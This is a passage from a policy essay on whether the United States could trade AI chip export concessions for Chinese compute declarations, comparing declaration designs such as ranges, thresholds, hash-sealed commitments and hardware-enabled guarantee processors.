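American critics can point out that chips would help China far more than a declaration would help the United States. If China has about two million H100-equivalents, the chips Washington had approved by May would increase that stock by more than 40 per cent, assuming they all reached Chinese companies. China could use those chips for years, while the national total it declared in return might only narrow an estimate American analysts already have and would soon be out of date.

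Another concern is who would get the chips. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, more than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, although three of the four named companies were not on the Pentagon's list when they received their licences. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that a Chinese university with close ties to the armed forces bought H200s in October despite being on an American export blacklist. If the Commerce Department can't keep chips from a university it has already blacklisted, critics will doubt that it can enforce the terms of a larger exchange.

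Washington may be able to learn some of the same things without offering China anything in return. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, which suggest that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If this method is reliable, publishing a model reveals something about the hardware used to train it. That gives the United States less reason to make concessions for the information and China less reason to hide it.

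Openly trading export controls for data would also be politically difficult, because it would attract more criticism that the administration is too accommodating to China. The Khaleej Times reports that Alibaba and ByteDance commented, through Nvidia, on the conditions Washington planned to attach to H200 sales. Exporters often discuss licence terms with the government, but this disclosure added to that criticism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", which does not suggest that he wants to loosen them.

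Supporters of an exchange can fairly reply that Washington has already loosened its controls without asking for a declaration. According to Tom's Hardware, some officials thought that H200 sales would slow China's progress towards making its own chips. If they were right, the sales served American interests with little downside for Washington. But this also makes it harder to ask China for something in return, and Beijing's import limits suggest that it too thought the sales could slow its chipmaking.

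Baker and colleagues argue that verification could make sweeping export bans unnecessary. If an exporter could check how a customer used its chips, the United States could forbid military uses and allow the rest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty based on this idea, under which only countries that met the standards of an international AI agency could import the most advanced chips. The treaty would begin with unique identifiers and a chip registry, then add random audits.

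Belfield's plan fits China's habit of joining institutions better than a direct swap of chips for data would. But it builds on American export controls, and China objects to rules that a bloc of countries writes and then offers to others. It also assumes access to advanced chips is a strong incentive, but Beijing has turned down most of the H200s it could have had.

### Ways to declare less

The other way to reach a deal is to make the declaration less harmful by limiting what it reveals. The simplest designs are ready now, but they either hide little or leave a lot unchecked. The most ambitious need hardware that doesn't exist yet.

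| Design | What it hides | What others can still check | Readiness | Must China trust a rival's hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Exact totals | Whether the total falls within the range, if a trusted inspector sees the real figure | Ready | No |
| High reporting thresholds | Small sites | Large sites | Ready | No |
| United States declares first | China's data, until its turn | American figures, then Chinese ones | Ready | No |
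| Neutral body | Raw data, from the rival government | The whole declaration, through the body's inspectors | Inspections are possible now, but the body does not exist | Only cameras and similar equipment |
| Sealed declaration | Every entry not yet opened | That nobody has changed the entries, and that opened ones are true | The mathematics is ready, but governments would need an agreed format | No, if it can check the software |
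| Limits on links between chips | Code, data and models | That the chips cannot efficiently join a large training run | Probably needs small changes to existing equipment | Very little |
| Guarantee processors | Everything except an agreed claim | Claims such as the maximum compute behind a model | One version might take under two years, and secure versions longer | Yes, unless both sides design or duplicate it |

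China could declare its total compute as a range, for instance between 1.5 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. However, the total is the figure that least needs protection, and someone must still see the exact figures to check the declaration. A range is more useful if it combines Chinese and foreign chips, because Washington could not then work out how many chips had been smuggled.

With a high threshold, China would not have to list sites that outsiders don't know about. Declaring only sites above 10 megawatts, the size that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find, would reveal little beyond how many chips each one holds. But if its sites were as efficient as Huawei's Horinger site, China could keep 400,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of its compute, in 100 sites of 4,000 each without having to declare any of them. Because several such sites could share one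 training run, Scher and Thiergart think a verifier may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Washington's export threshold of roughly 750 H100s suggests that it would not accept a threshold as high as 10 megawatts.

If the United States declared first, China would see what a declaration looked like before making its own. But China might not follow, as it never did after the United States disclosed how many nuclear warheads it had in 2010. Washington could deposit its figures with a third party that would release them to Beijing only when the Chinese figures arrived. That would prevent the United States from disclosing its figures without receiving China's, but Beijing might not regard it as going first.

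A neutral body could collect the full data and tell each government only whether the other was complying. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. But Petrie and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find a body that both sides trust. Belfield would build an agency out of the network of government AI safety institutes, but the founding members he lists are the United States and its partners. China would probably prefer the UN, though it would also remember that the CIA penetrated the UN's inspection teams in Iraq.

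### How a sealed declaration would work

A government can commit itself to a declaration without showing it to anyone. It runs each entry through a hash function, which turns the entry into a short string of characters. Changing even one digit of the entry would produce a different string, and nobody can feasibly recover the entry from the string. China would give Washington the strings and keep the entries. If China later revealed an entry, American officials would hash it and check that the result matched the string China had given them.

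China would have to add a long secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise Washington could hash every plausible entry and look for a match. Serial numbers would be especially easy to guess, because Nvidia knows which ones it has issued and a computer could test millions of them in seconds.

Opening a sample can expose false entries. If 10 entries out of 1,000 are false and inspectors open and check 100 at random, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. A sample can't reveal a site that China left out. But if American intelligence found a suspicious building, Washington could ask China to open the entry for that address, and China could not add one later.

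Opening the declaration in stages would also help with distrust. China could open one batch of entries for each instalment of a concession, so neither side would lose much if the other stopped. The delay would also reduce China's exposure, because chip counts go out of date quickly. China would want to open addresses last, because they stay accurate for longer.

### Checks built into hardware

Workloads are the hardest thing to verify without exposing secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe one relatively simple method, which is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside, which could carry text answers to users but not the data that a large training run needs to exchange. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. Because the device that slows the outside link only restricts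 traffic, Chinese engineers could build it and Americans could test it.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would allow far more detailed claims. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors all data going in or out of the AI chip. The processor signs statements about the AI chip's work with a secret key. Many processors can combine their statements into one, for example that a model's training used less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the actual amount. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the key is erased and the processor can no longer sign statements about the chip.

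Estimates of when on-chip checks could be ready depend on how secure they must be. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to be less secure and more limited in the rules they can support. Baker and colleagues also consider network taps and power meters, which could be fitted outside existing chips, but think a determined state could evade both these and on-chip checks until research makes substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation, though Beijing would probably regard encouraging its engineers to report to foreigners as espionage.

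If secure hardware becomes available, it could quickly cover most of China's compute, because official capacity has been growing fast. At the recent pace, a rule that applied only to new chips would cover more than half of the total within a year, assuming the growth comes from new chips. Both Huawei and Nvidia would have to adopt the design.

After its dispute with Nvidia over the H20, China would be unlikely to accept a guarantee processor that an American company had designed alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and accepts that even an open design might contain flaws that reviewers would miss. It suggests that rivals could design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other.

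If the two sides could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and every device would contain both. The device would lock unless their outputs matched, so a secret flaw in one processor would not be enough to fool the other side. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure around the processors, and nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's might make that possible.

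Even if the design is sound, an attacker could tamper with devices in the factory, so Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test one finished device in every thousand, chosen at random. If the attacker had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. With 100, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Random testing therefore works best against cheating that needs many chips, such as a secret training run, and less well against model theft, which might require compromising only one device.

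Beijing would care most about whether the hardware could switch its chips off. Petrie and colleagues describe optional versions of the hardware that stop a chip from working unless it has a current licence or a recent software update. Washington would be more willing to sell chips that it could disable, but selling them would give Washington the same power that China's regulator accused Nvidia of building into the H20. China could more easily accept a processor that only reports on the chip's work, with governments deciding how to respond to any violation.
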